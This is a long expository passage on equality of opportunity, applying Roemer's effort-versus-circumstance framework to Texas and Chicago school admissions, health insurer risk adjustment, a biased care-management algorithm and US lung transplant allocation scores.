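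### The top tenth in Texas

Texas adopted a similar rule for other reasons. In 1996, a federal appeals court ruled against the use of race in admissions there, and the share of black, Hispanic and Native American students at the University of Texas at Austin fell from 20 to 16 per cent between 1995 and 1997. The legislature responded with a law that, from 1998, guaranteed students in the top 10 per cent of their high school class a place at any public university in the state. In Roemer's terms, the type is the high school and the measure of effort is class rank. Students outside the top tenth still competed on test scores, class rank, essays and other factors, but for fewer places.

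By 2003, 70 per cent of Austin's freshmen from Texas schools had entered through the guarantee. Black, Denning and Rothstein (2020), in *Winners and Losers?*, studied who gained and who lost. The state had not recorded class rank before the law, so they trained a program to predict it from test scores, courses and absences. They compared two affected groups with students whose chances of entering Austin had hardly changed.

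| | Likely top-tenth students at schools that had sent few students to Austin | Students probably below the top tenth at schools that had sent many |
|---|---|---|
| Average percentile on state tests | 85 to 89 | 75 to 80 |
| Share attending Austin before the law | About 4% | 17% |
| Change in that share | +5.3 points | −3.7 points |
| Change in share attending any public four-year college in Texas | +6.6 points | No significant change |
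| Graduation | Rose | Did not fall |
| Later earnings | Some evidence of a rise | Did not fall |

The gainers had better test scores than the losers, so on this evidence the law corrected an old advantage of feeder schools more than it lowered standards. But the researchers identified the gainers largely by their test scores, so they will have missed students with high grades and low scores. Their groups are also imprecise, so the effects were probably at least twice as large as estimated for students who actually gained access to Austin, and at least one and a half times as large for those who actually lost it.

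In a 2022 summary, Black and colleagues say that the gainers who enrolled at Austin graduated at about the same rate as its average student. This counts against mismatch theory, which predicts that students admitted under such rules will struggle. The rise in earnings is less certain because the estimate depends on choices the researchers made.

The study cannot fully explain why gaining a place helped students when losing one did no measurable harm. Those who lost places may have had more support at home, so which college they attended mattered less. The law also came with publicity, including a letter to the parents of every qualifying student, and some of the students who gained places might not otherwise have gone to college at all.

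Class rank depends on who else is in the class, so a student can raise her rank by choosing a weaker school. Cullen, Long and Reback, in *Jockeying for Position*, followed Texas students from eighth to tenth grade before and after the law. At least 5 per cent of those with both a reason and an opportunity to change their choice of high school did so to improve their chances of reaching the top tenth. Most chose the neighbourhood school over a more competitive one. Whatever their own race, these students typically displaced minority students from the top tenth.

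Few students could make such a move, and Black and colleagues cite an estimate of only 211 statewide. The incentive has grown since then because places outside the guarantee became scarcer. Moving also helpfully mixes strong students with weaker ones, but it undermines the use of the high school as a type. Changing schools at 14 doesn't make a student's childhood deprived if she has spent eight years in good schools, so a stricter rule would rank her against pupils from her earlier school.

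### Neighbourhood tiers in Chicago

Chicago's selective public high schools use the neighbourhood as the type. The city adopted the system in 2010, after a federal court had ended the desegregation order that allowed it to consider race. Officials rate each census tract on measures such as income, parents' education and home ownership, and sort the tracts into four tiers with about equal numbers of children. Each school fills 30 per cent of its places with the highest-scoring applicants in the city. It divides the rest equally among the tiers and fills each tier's share with that tier's highest-scoring applicants.

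Applicants from the poorest tier can therefore enter the most popular schools with lower scores than applicants from the richest tier. But the tiers are an inefficient way to achieve racial diversity. Glenn Ellison and Parag Pathak estimated in 2021 that, at the two most competitive schools, the city could have had the same racial mix with about a quarter of the fall in average scores that the tiers caused if it had considered race directly. They also found that racial quotas would have brought in more low-income students than the tiers did.

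A 2020 study by Lisa Barrow, Lauren Sartain and Marisa de la Torre compared applicants just above and just below the cut-offs for selective schools. Admission did not raise test scores overall. Students from poor neighbourhoods who got in earned lower grades than they would have elsewhere and were less likely to go on to a selective college, probably because they ranked lower among stronger classmates. Colleges that reward high class rank may therefore penalise the students whom an earlier admission rule helped into a better school.

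Families can also exploit the tiers. Moving a few streets may put a child in a different tier, and giving a false address can do the same for less money. A rich family in a poor tract benefits without doing either. Chicago could reduce the problem by using each family's own income, but it would then have to collect and check that information.

### After the 2023 ruling

In June 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the US Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, but they may not favour her for her race itself. Higher Ed Dive reports that the University of Texas System had brought back race-conscious admissions in 2005, while the state's percentage guarantee was still in force, so Texas used both at once.

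The ruling excludes race, a circumstance that makes a large difference in Roemer's figures. When he and Betts defined types by parents' education alone, their ideal school spending reduced the share of black men in the lowest fifth of earners only from 38.1 to 35.3 per cent. When they included race, the ideal budget gave each black pupil at least $8,840 and each white pupil no more than $2,610, and average wages fell by about 2 per cent. Roemer concludes that a policy probably has to refer to race to reduce racial inequality, although he allows that some combination of other characteristics might come close.

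Rules based on schools have survived so far. Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, reserves places for each local middle school equal to 1.5 per cent of that school's eighth-grade class. In February 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the policy. The Texas guarantee also continues, but Austin has too few places for everyone who qualifies. State law lets the university tighten the threshold so that automatic admissions fill no more than 75 per cent of the class, and for students entering in autumn 2026 it guaranteed places only to the top 5 per cent.

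Until September 2025, the College Board, which runs the SAT, offered colleges a tool called Landscape. It showed how an applicant's score compared with others at her school and gave data on her neighbourhood's income, education, housing and crime, but included nothing about race. The College Board withdrew it, citing changes in federal and state policy on the use of demographic and geographic information. Without such data, a college that recruits nationally may not know that Rosa's 1250 is exceptional for her school.

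### What a percentile leaves in

A type, such as a school, always groups together students whose unchosen circumstances differ. If Rosa's parents are doctors but she attends a poor school, she may be at the 95th percentile of her school but only the 60th among doctors' children. Ranking her within her school then counts her parents' help as her own effort. This happens in Texas, where Black and colleagues note that the top students in each school tend to be whiter and richer than their classmates.

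Roemer (2024), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, recommends measuring as many circumstances as the data allow. Sex, race, rural or urban background, four levels of parental income and four of IQ already divide people into 128 types, and Swedish records are detailed enough for more than a thousand. He accepts that some circumstances will still be missing, but argues that the error runs in a known direction, because leaving them out counts too much as effort and so leads to too little compensation. Even with this undercompensation, he calculated in his 2002 paper that Italy, Britain and the US would need much higher income taxes to equalise opportunity, although several northern European countries already taxed more than his method required.

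The defence works better for a national budget than for a university choosing between individual applicants. A school budget based on coarse types may still give poor pupils more than they get now. In an admissions round based on the same types, the doctors' daughter gets a place that another student at her school would have won under a finer ranking, and being right on average doesn't make the policy any better for the other student. Roemer says the theory aims to get statistical outcomes approximately right.

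Percentiles also reward inborn talent unless the planner treats it as a circumstance, which Roemer thinks planners arguably should. When he added IQ to parents' education in a study of income tax, the US tax rate that would best equalise opportunity rose from 65 to 72 per cent. A university could rank applicants within bands of ability, but it would then turn away brilliant students who work moderately hard in favour of weak ones who work very hard, which few universities would want. Libertarians would reject this on principle. CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a report from a US computing research group, cites Nozick for the view that people may keep what they win in the genetic lottery.

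Even a perfect measure of talent would not fully separate luck from effort, because talent can affect how hard someone tries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adam has little talent and makes little effort, while Beatrice has plenty of talent and works hard. If their talents had been swapped, each would have behaved like the other. Claude has little talent but works hard, and would also work hard with plenty of talent. If talent is a circumstance, Roemer's method ranks Beatrice and Claude equally, since each tries harder than others with similar talent. Adam can object that Beatrice works harder than he does only because of luck. An allocator could instead reward the effort people would make on average across different levels of talent, but Beatrice would then get less than Claude for the same actual work.

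Willingness to try may also come from parents. Roemer's percentiles remove differences between the average efforts of different types, but not differences within a type, where one child may have more encouraging parents than another. Roemer, in *How to Equalize Opportunities*, replies that a society can adopt such policies without first solving the problem of free will. He would let each society decide what to hold people responsible for, and he generally holds people responsible for actions they take after calm, conscious thought. When a colleague suggested treating brain scans as circumstances, he refused, because every action has a corresponding brain state, whether or not the person is responsible for it.

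That reply is reasonable for adults, but Roemer's view of children creates a problem for university admissions. He thinks people are not responsible for what they do below some age in adolescence, and suggests 16 as an example. Everything a child has done by then should count as a circumstance. A class rank at 17 or an SAT score would therefore mostly measure things for which the student is not responsible, leaving a university very little effort to reward. Roemer accepts that this has radical implications, and says the best remedy is to help children much earlier.

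### The case for the higher score

A desert theorist can argue for Owen on grounds of effort as well as achievement. Roemer gives the example of Jack, a white man from an advantaged background, and Jill, a black woman from a disadvantaged one, who are both at the 60th percentile of their types. He says they have made equal efforts even if Jack studied for many more hours. Someone who thinks effort means hours will disagree. Owen may have worked harder than Rosa and still be at the 60th percentile, because his classmates worked harder too. Roemer can answer that studying was easier for Owen, but he needs evidence of this. If some of the difference between the schools comes from choices the students are responsible for, comparing percentiles ignores a difference that ought to count.

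Owen has also achieved more on the test. Neither he nor Rosa chose their school, and he may feel that the university is penalising him for having hard-working classmates. His complaint is fair if places are meant to reward what applicants know. It is weaker if applicants deserve places for what they have contributed to others, since neither score has yet benefited anyone else.

Universities more often defend test scores as predictions. Arif Khan and colleagues point out that employers and banks need people who are qualified now, and have little use for those who would have been qualified in better circumstances. Roemer partly agrees. He would not equalise the chances of short people to play professional basketball, because millions of fans would be worse off, and he thinks passing the exams required of surgeons should depend entirely on merit. For admission to medical school, he would consider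 both merit and opportunity. If admitting disadvantaged students made surgery worse, he says, society would have to correct the disadvantage at an earlier age.

But a higher score may not mean a better student. Arif Khan and colleagues say the SAT overstates the potential of students who can afford a lot of preparation and understates the potential of those who can't. Some of Owen's 100-point lead may therefore be a prediction error, which a university should correct even if it doesn't care about equality. The Texas results don't show how much of the lead is error, because the gainers Black and colleagues could identify had higher test scores than the losers, whereas Rosa's score is lower than Owen's. To find out, a university would have to compare how students like Rosa and students like Owen do after admission. If they did equally well, Owen's higher score would not be a reason to expect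 better results from him, and his case would have to rest on what he deserves for earning it.

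## Health payments and the conflict between compensation and equal reward

Unlike a university, which can only admit or reject Rosa, a health system divides money, so it can compensate people by whatever amount it thinks right. Even so, two reasonable principles can conflict. The compensation principle, which Roemer's percentiles are used to apply, requires equal outcomes for equal effort. The equal-reward principle requires that people in the same circumstances receive the same transfer, whatever their effort. Economists showed in the 1990s that an allocator often cannot satisfy both, even with perfect information. This problem arises every year in the formulas used to pay health insurers.

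### What a payment formula compensates

Belgium, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland all stop health insurers from charging people more because they are ill. On its own, this rule gives insurers a reason to avoid ill people. If everybody pays a premium of €2,000, an insurer gains €1,000 on a member whose care costs €1,000 and loses €1,000 on one whose care costs €3,000. Even if the law forbids the insurer to turn the second person away, the insurer can still put her off, for instance by offering poor service to people with her condition.

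Risk adjustment is the usual remedy. A formula predicts each member's costs from information such as age and medical history, and insurers receive more for members with higher predicted costs. In countries such as Belgium, Israel and the Netherlands, the money comes from a central fund that collects contributions from the public. In Switzerland, it comes from insurers with healthier members. The Swiss guide *Risk Adjustment in a Nutshell*, from Gemeinsame Einrichtung KVG, says that without such payments a wasteful insurer could dominate the market just by keeping healthier members.

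If the formula refunded whatever an insurer spent, the insurer would have no reason to control costs, so somebody has to decide which differences in cost to compensate. Schokkaert, Beck and colleagues (2006), in *Acceptable costs and risk adjustment*, argue that this is an ethical question about what individuals are responsible for, though people often treat it as a technical one. For example, a society might leave people to pay for some cosmetic surgery themselves but still think it unfair for someone to pay more because she is ill. A libertarian could object to the whole arrangement, since in a free market each person would pay a premium that reflected her own expected costs.

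If the insurers are the claimants, their members' health is a circumstance, and how efficiently they buy care is their effort.

### Why one transfer cannot satisfy both principles

The conflict is easier to see with four farmers. They differ in their land, which they did not choose, and in how hard they work. On good land, a farmer earns 10 if she works hard and 6 if she doesn't. On bad land, she earns 4 if she works hard and 2 if she doesn't. An authority knows all this and can move money between the farmers, but has none of its own to add.

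The compensation principle requires the two farmers who work hard to end up equally well off, so the one on bad land must receive a transfer 6 higher than the one on good land. For the two who work less, the gap must be 4. But the equal-reward principle requires farmers on the same kind of land to receive the same transfer, which makes the gap the same at both levels of effort. No set of transfers can therefore satisfy both principles.

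Land and work interact in this example, because hard work adds 4 to a farmer's income on good land but only 2 on bad land. Ana's tool and her effort also interact, since each hour she works yields three times as much as an hour of Ben's.

Walter Bossert and Marc Fleurbaey did much of the early work on this problem. Fleurbaey and Bossert (1996), in *Redistribution and compensation*, study rules that remove the effect of some characteristics on people's incomes while preserving the effect of others. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2006), in *Compensation and responsibility*, survey the results that followed. Let *v*(*c*, *e*) be the income, before transfers, of someone with circumstances *c* and effort *e*. Compensation requires the gap in transfers at each level of effort to be

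*v*(good, *e*) − *v*(bad, *e*)

Equal reward requires that gap to be the same at every level of effort. An allocator can therefore satisfy both principles in every case if and only if income has the form

*v*(*c*, *e*) = *g*(*c*) + *h*(*e*)

so that one part depends only on circumstances, the other depends only on effort, and the two simply add. Suppose hard work on bad land brought in 6 instead of 4. Bad land would then cost a farmer 4 however hard she worked. The authority could take 2 from each farmer on good land and give 2 to each on bad land. The hard workers would both have 8, the others would both have 4, and the conflict would be gone.

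When effects do interact, either compensation or equal reward can be defended. Someone who favours compensation can point out that the hard worker on bad land gets only half the usual return on her work because of the land. Transfers that don't depend on effort leave part of her disadvantage uncompensated. Fleurbaey and Maniquet give the reply that people who are responsible for their effort can't complain about how it affects what they receive. They connect equal reward with the libertarian idea that the state should stay neutral about inequalities it accepts, though a thorough libertarian would not tax the good land at all.

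Compensation can also mean paying idle people more than hard-working ones, which many people who want to help the disadvantaged would not want to do. Suppose hard work could overcome most of the disadvantage, so that bad land left a hard worker 2 worse off and an idle one 6 worse off. If the authority took the same amount from both farmers on good land, it would have to pay the idle farmer on bad land more than the hard-working one to make farmers who work equally hard equally well off.

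### Two compromises

Economists have developed two main families of rules for such cases, and each keeps one principle in full.

Under conditional equality, the authority chooses a reference level of effort and sets transfers that would equalise incomes if everyone worked at that level. If the reference is low effort, farmers would earn 6 on good land and 2 on bad land, an average of 4. The authority therefore takes 2 from each farmer on good land and gives 2 to each farmer on bad land, however hard they actually work.

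An egalitarian-equivalent rule instead starts from reference circumstances. If the reference is good land, the authority calculates what each farmer would have earned on it, which is 10 for each hard worker and 6 for each of the others. These incomes total 32, but the four farmers have only 22 between them, so each gets 2.5 less than she would have earned on good land.

| | Good land, high effort | Good land, low effort | Bad land, high effort | Bad land, low effort |
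|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income before transfers | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Transfer under conditional equality | −2 | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| Final outcome | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Transfer under the egalitarian-equivalent rule | −2.5 | −2.5 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| Final outcome | 7.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 3.5 |

Conditional equality satisfies equal reward but not full compensation. The two low-effort farmers end up with the same amount, but the hard worker on bad land still ends up with 2 less than the hard worker on good land. The egalitarian-equivalent rule satisfies compensation, but it violates equal reward because it gives the two farmers on bad land different transfers.

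The results also depend on the choice of reference, which neither principle determines. With high effort as the reference, conditional equality would transfer 3 instead of 2, and the final outcomes would be 7, 3, 7 and 5. The idle farmer on bad land would then be better off than the idle farmer on good land. With bad land as the reference, the egalitarian-equivalent rule would give 6.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 4.5, so hard work would bring only 2 more than low effort instead of 4. An authority that wants to reward effort generously will prefer good land as the reference, but it needs a reason beyond the compensation principle.

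Fleurbaey and Peragine, in *Ex Ante Versus Ex Post Equality of Opportunity*, trace the conflict to whether opportunities are judged before or after effort is known. Suppose the authority splits the difference between the two versions of conditional equality and transfers 2.5. Farmers on good land end up with 7.5 or 3.5, and those on bad land with 6.5 or 4.5. Before anyone has decided how hard to work, both kinds of land offer an average of 5.5, so opportunities look equal. Afterwards, the hard worker on bad land has 1 less than the hard worker on good land, and she can reasonably say that her land still puts her at a disadvantage. Fleurbaey and Peragine prove that even a weak form of compensation judged before effort is known can conflict with compensation judged afterwards, so an allocator can still face a conflict even if it ignores reward.

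### The same conflict between insurers

Schokkaert, Dhaene and Van De Voorde (1998) applied this theory to health insurance in Belgium. In their setting, compensation means that an insurer should have no reason to prefer a healthy member to a sick one. Equal reward means that two insurers should receive the same payment for members with the same health needs, even if one insurer spends more. These two requirements inevitably conflict if sickness and inefficiency interact.

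Suppose an efficient insurer spends €1,000 a year on a young member and €3,000 on an old one, while a wasteful insurer spends €1,200 and €3,600. An old member costs €2,000 more than a young one at the efficient insurer and €2,400 more at the wasteful one. If the insurers are the same size and each has equal numbers of young and old members, the two compromises give the following results.

| | Efficient insurer, young member | Efficient insurer, old member | Wasteful insurer, young member | Wasteful insurer, old member |
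|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | €1,000 | €3,000 | €1,200 | €3,600 |
| Payment under conditional equality | €1,100 | €3,300 | €1,100 | €3,300 |
| Gain or loss | +€100 | +€300 | −€100 | −€300 |
| Payment under the egalitarian-equivalent rule | €1,200 | €3,200 | €1,000 | €3,400 |
| Gain or loss | +€200 | +€200 | −€200 | −€200 |

Under conditional equality, the wasteful insurer loses more on old members than on young ones, so it has a reason to deter old people. Under the egalitarian-equivalent rule, neither insurer has a reason to prefer members of a particular age, but the wasteful insurer gets €200 more than the efficient one for an old person with the same needs.

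Schokkaert and Van de Voorde (2007), in *Direct versus indirect standardization in risk adjustment*, find that almost all existing systems pay insurers the same amount for the same kind of patient. The exception was a scheme proposed for Ireland, which calculated transfers from each insurer's own costs and worked much like the egalitarian-equivalent rule. They doubt that politicians would accept such a rule if they understood that it pays insurers different amounts for the same patient. There is another argument against the rule in this example. Under conditional equality, the efficient insurer gains most from old members, and it saves €600 a year on each old person who joins from the wasteful one. The pressure to select may therefore do some good if old people can switch easily, although it will hurt those who stay where they are unwelcome.

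A second, avoidable fault of the standard method is that it predicts costs only from members' characteristics and leaves out differences between insurers. If most old people belong to the wasteful insurer, the formula attributes some of its waste to old age, and every insurer receives too much for its old members. Schokkaert and Van De Voorde (2006), in *Incentives for risk selection and omitted variables in the risk adjustment formula*, recommend including factors that should not be compensated when estimating costs, then removing their effect when calculating payments. In the example, the regulator would estimate how much each insurer wastes, then pay both as if they wasted the same amount.

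Belgium treats the supply of medical care in this way. Schokkaert and Van de Voorde (2000), in *Risk adjustment and the fear of markets*, explain that the Belgian formula uses medical supply to predict spending but leaves it out when setting the payments. Belgium's insurers, which are non-profit sickness funds, therefore bear the extra cost where plentiful care leads people to use more of it. This is hard to justify as holding the funds responsible for their effort, because Schokkaert and colleagues report that the reform gave the funds no new ways to control costs. It makes more sense if the patients are the claimants, since money would otherwise go to places with more care instead of places with more illness.

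### Predicting cost or predicting illness

An insurer's formula predicts cost because the insurer has to pay it. American health systems have also used cost predictions to decide which patients should get extra help, which is much harder to defend. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that selects people for care management programmes, which offer patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses.

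The study used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked a doctor to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race, but at the 97th percentile Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

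This happened because the developers had trained the algorithm to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. Its scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The hospital treated the correct prediction that Black patients would cost less as a sign that they were healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the lower spending, including poor transport, jobs or children that leave little time for appointments, lower trust in doctors, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

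To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the next patients in line from each group were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which an algorithm would have to predict, so it does not show what a better algorithm would have achieved. The researchers therefore used the hospital's own data to train three new algorithms that differed only in what they were trained to predict.

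| Target | Share of all costs among the top 3% of patients | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost almost doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way accounted for more of the chronic illness and nearly as much of the avoidable cost. Only their share of total costs fell substantially, which matters only if the programme's purpose is to find high-cost patients.

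Even a hospital whose only aim is to save money would do better to predict avoidable costs than total costs, because care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies and increases spending on things like primary care. That change alone raises the Black share by half. There is still a reasonable case for predicting total costs. Saving money was part of the programme's purpose, insurance claims record costs precisely, and patients who will be very expensive may be the ones whose costs a nurse can most reduce. An evaluation of ten widely used algorithms had also judged them by how well they predicted cost.

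The choice of target determines what the algorithm counts as need. A seriously ill woman who can't get to a clinic has little need if the target is cost, but a lot if it is chronic illness. A luck egalitarian will prefer chronic illness as the target, because the bus route that keeps her from the clinic is a circumstance she did not choose. But a luck egalitarian may also want to know which diseases patients could have avoided, which a count of illnesses doesn't show. Someone who wants the programme to do as much good as possible should not be fully satisfied with any of the three targets, because they all rely on the assumption that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, which Obermeyer and colleagues did not test.

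Doctors corrected very little of the problem, although they could see patients' records and make their own decisions. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2 per cent if it had chosen the same number by predicted illness. Changing what the algorithm predicted corrected more of the problem. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

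### Extra money for deprived patients

This finding also creates a problem for risk adjustment. A formula fitted to past spending will predict low costs for people who have been getting too little care, and the more accurate its predictions are, the less insurers will be paid to cover these people. Insurers would then have no reason to avoid such patients, but no extra money to treat them properly. To change that, a payer has to pay more than the predicted cost. This makes deprived patients profitable, which is usually a fault in a payment formula, but here it gives insurers and doctors a reason to seek them out.

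Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, adjusts payments for patients' social needs in a trial scheme called ACO REACH. The scheme involves accountable care organisations (ACOs), groups of doctors and hospitals that keep part of the savings if their patients cost less than a benchmark. The journal AJMC reports that a new measure of local deprivation replaced the earlier index for 2025, and that some regions gain more from the new measure than others.

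Medicare has since withdrawn some of its adjustments for disadvantage and kept others under new names. In October 2025 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, announced that from 2026 it would stop applying a health equity adjustment to ACOs' quality scores in its Shared Savings Program (CMS, 2025). The same rules kept a separate adjustment to the spending benchmark but gave it a name that makes its purpose less clear. According to a summary by the consultancy HPA (2025), the "health equity benchmark adjustment" became the "population adjustment".

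A less noticeable change in CMS's *ACO REACH Model Performance Year 2026 Model Update* may matter more. An ordinary group's own past spending determines 60 per cent of the blend used to set its benchmark, up from 55, and regional spending determines the rest. If a group's patients have long received less care than their neighbours, the change lowers its benchmark and carries more of the old shortfall into the new payments.

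Private insurers that cover Medicare patients are also losing a bonus for good results among disadvantaged members. Hooper Lundy's *CMS Cuts Excellent Health Outcomes for All Reward Program* (2026) reports that for 2027 CMS will return to an older bonus for consistently high performance across all members. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS locks in MA star ratings overhaul, bumps proposed special enrollment window* quotes an association of health plans welcoming the end of the "flawed Health Equity Index", the bonus's former name. A single standard stops insurers from excusing bad care by pointing to their members' poverty. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that common quality measures, such as deaths and readmissions, penalise hospitals that serve poor people. Under the compensation principle, two insurers that try equally hard should earn the same bonus, and a single standard won't ensure that if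 one has much poorer members.

ACO REACH ends on 31 December 2026, and Jones Day's *Take the LEAD* describes its successor, a ten-year scheme called LEAD. CMS says in a memo that LEAD's payment formulas will protect ACOs from the cost of "unavoidable health events". That phrase is close to a definition of brute luck, but the protection is for doctors, against the bad luck of having a patient fall ill. It doesn't correct for patients whose costs are low because they have struggled to get care.

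The Netherlands includes disadvantage in the main formula. In a Rotterdam master's thesis, Seinen (2025) asks whether two of the characteristics it uses, socioeconomic status and source of income, are worth the complexity they add. These characteristics are meant to offset insurers' predictable profits and losses, so an insurer receives more for a poor person only to the extent that people like her have cost more in the past.

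## Scores that rank patients for donated organs

Although a health insurer's payment can be adjusted by a few euros for a patient's age, donor lungs usually go to one person, and the people ranked below her may die waiting. Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026) report in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* that 3,710 people joined the US waiting list for lungs in 2024. Hospitals transplanted 3,340 lungs from deceased donors that year, and nearly 1,000 patients were still waiting. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national system, ranks patients with a formula that combines several of the disputed principles.

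### What earns points for lungs

Before 2005, lungs went mainly to whoever had waited longest. A score based on medical need and expected benefit then replaced waiting time. The review *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* credits the score with large gains, citing a study in which the median wait fell from almost three years to less than 141 days. But the score ranked patients only within 36 classes, defined partly by distance from the donor, so a desperately ill patient 251 nautical miles away could rank below a much healthier one at 249.

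Since March 2023, OPTN has combined all the factors it uses to rank lung transplant candidates into a single score out of 100. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists the original weights and the ones that replaced them in May 2026.

| What earns points | Maximum from 2023 | Maximum since May 2026 | Reason it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little time left without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 | Help the worst-off |
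| Long expected survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 | Do the most good |
| Blood type, height or antibodies that rule out many donors | 15 | 14.17 | Compensate brute luck |
| Being under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 | Favour those who have had least life |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 | Reward contribution |
| Being close to the donor | 10 | 15 | Save time and money |

The two largest items often conflict, because the sickest patients tend to do worse after surgery. A luck egalitarian can also object that the survival points penalise people for a diagnosis they did not choose. Two doctors at Tampa General Hospital make a similar complaint in a public comment to OPTN, saying that older patients with scarring of the lungs get fewer points because their predicted survival is lower, although a transplant can still do them a lot of good. The reply is that ignoring survival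 altogether would sometimes mean giving lungs to someone who would gain a few months instead of someone who would gain years.

A patient's diagnosis affects both her urgency points and her survival points, but any part she played in causing the disease does not. Smoking, for example, is not a factor in either calculation.

### Two patients and three versions of the score

Let *d* be the number of days a patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant, and *f* the number she can expect to live in the five years (1,826 days) after one. Under the 2023 weights, she gets

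urgency points = 25 × (25<sup>1 − *d*/365</sup> − 1) ÷ 24

survival points = 25 × *f* ÷ 1,826

Urgency points rise steeply as expected survival falls. A patient expected to live for half of the next year gets only 4.2 of the 25 points, and most of the rest go to patients with a few weeks to live. Shin and colleagues list this steepness as a weakness of the formula because it may favour patients who are already too ill to benefit. The 20 points for age are large by comparison, since an adult would need to have about 24 days to live to get as many from urgency.

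Suppose a donor with blood type O has died. Nora has type O blood and is 800 nautical miles away. She can expect to live 146 days of the next year without a transplant and three of the next five years with one. Omar has type A blood and is 100 nautical miles away. He can expect to live 292 days of the next year without a transplant and four of the next five years with one. Both are adults, neither has donated an organ, and neither has any points for height or antibodies.

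| | Nora, March 2023 | Omar, March 2023 | Nora, September 2023 | Omar, September 2023 | Nora, May 2026 | Omar, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 6.14 | 0.94 | 6.14 | 0.94 | 5.80 | 0.89 |
| Survival | 15.00 | 20.00 | 15.00 | 20.00 | 14.17 | 18.89 |
| Blood type | 0.46 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 0.30 | 4.72 | 0.29 |
| Distance | 7.69 | 8.84 | 7.69 | 8.84 | 6.75 | 13.20 |
| Total | 29.29 | **29.83** | **33.83** | 30.08 | 31.44 | **33.27** |

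Omar gets the lungs under the first and third versions and Nora gets them under the second, although nothing about either patient has changed.

### Where the weights came from

*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes how OPTN's lung committee chose the numbers 25, 20 and 5, which don't follow from any theory of justice. Analysts first worked out what weights the old rules implied for adult donors' lungs. Distance made up 81 per cent of a patient's priority, the medical score 10 per cent, blood type 5 per cent and age 4 per cent.

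The committee then invited patients, families, hospital staff and the public to compare the attributes in pairs, and 196 people responded. On average they cared most about children, survival after a transplant, urgency and biological disadvantage. They ranked efficiency and past donation lower, except for respondents from organisations that recover donated organs.

The first round of simulations then included one set of weights that gave biology 40 per cent and another that gave efficiency 40 per cent. A second round compared efficiency weights of 10, 15 and 20 per cent, with urgency weighted either the same as survival or about twice as much. Simulated deaths on the waiting list fell under every version in that round. Researchers at MIT also used machine learning to map the trade-offs and found, for example, that raising children's priority above 30 per cent would not benefit them further.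 OPTN chose equal weights for urgency and survival, and 10 per cent for efficiency.

The committee used popular judgment more carefully than most allocators do, because it combined people's values with estimates of what each choice would do. But its 196 volunteers, many of them recruited through transplant organisations, do not represent the public. They also compared attributes in the abstract. Deciding that blood type should count for 5 per cent does not settle how many points a patient with type O should get, and OPTN got those points badly wrong.

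### How the score failed patients with type O

Patients with type O can accept lungs only from donors with type O, who make up half of all donors. The committee gave blood type a maximum of 5 points but used a curve that saves nearly all of them for patients who can accept almost nobody:

points = 5 × (100<sup>*q*</sup> − 1) ÷ 99

Here *q* is the share of donors that a patient's blood type rules out. No blood type rules out more than half, so no patient could get more than 0.455 points, although the nominal maximum was 5.

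Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, reports that in the first three months, transplants for patients with type O fell from 308 to 276, while they rose for every other blood type. The type O share of transplants dropped from 45.8 to 35.4 per cent, although these patients were still about half of those waiting. They had also become more urgent than other patients by the time they got their lungs.

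The committee had considered giving blood type more weight but decided against it because simulations predicted that patients with type O would do better under the new score. After the results came in, analysts found that the simulation had matched patients with lungs of incompatible blood types, so many of the extra type O transplants it predicted could not have taken place.

The share of donors also understates how disadvantaged these patients are. Patients with type O blood can use only type O lungs, and they compete for them with patients of every other blood type, who can also accept them. The old rules generally gave priority to patients with the donor's own blood type. Without that priority, the share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3 to 67.5 per cent.

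The correction took effect on 27 September 2023. It rescaled *q* so that type O counts as 1, and it replaced the base of 100 with 25. This gives type O the full 5 points, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. OPTN reports that type O transplants increased after the correction, and that the overall transplant rate was 16 per cent higher a year after the new score began. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review from February 2026, finds that fewer patients die on the waiting list under the score, but that patients with type O and those with many antibodies are still at a disadvantage.

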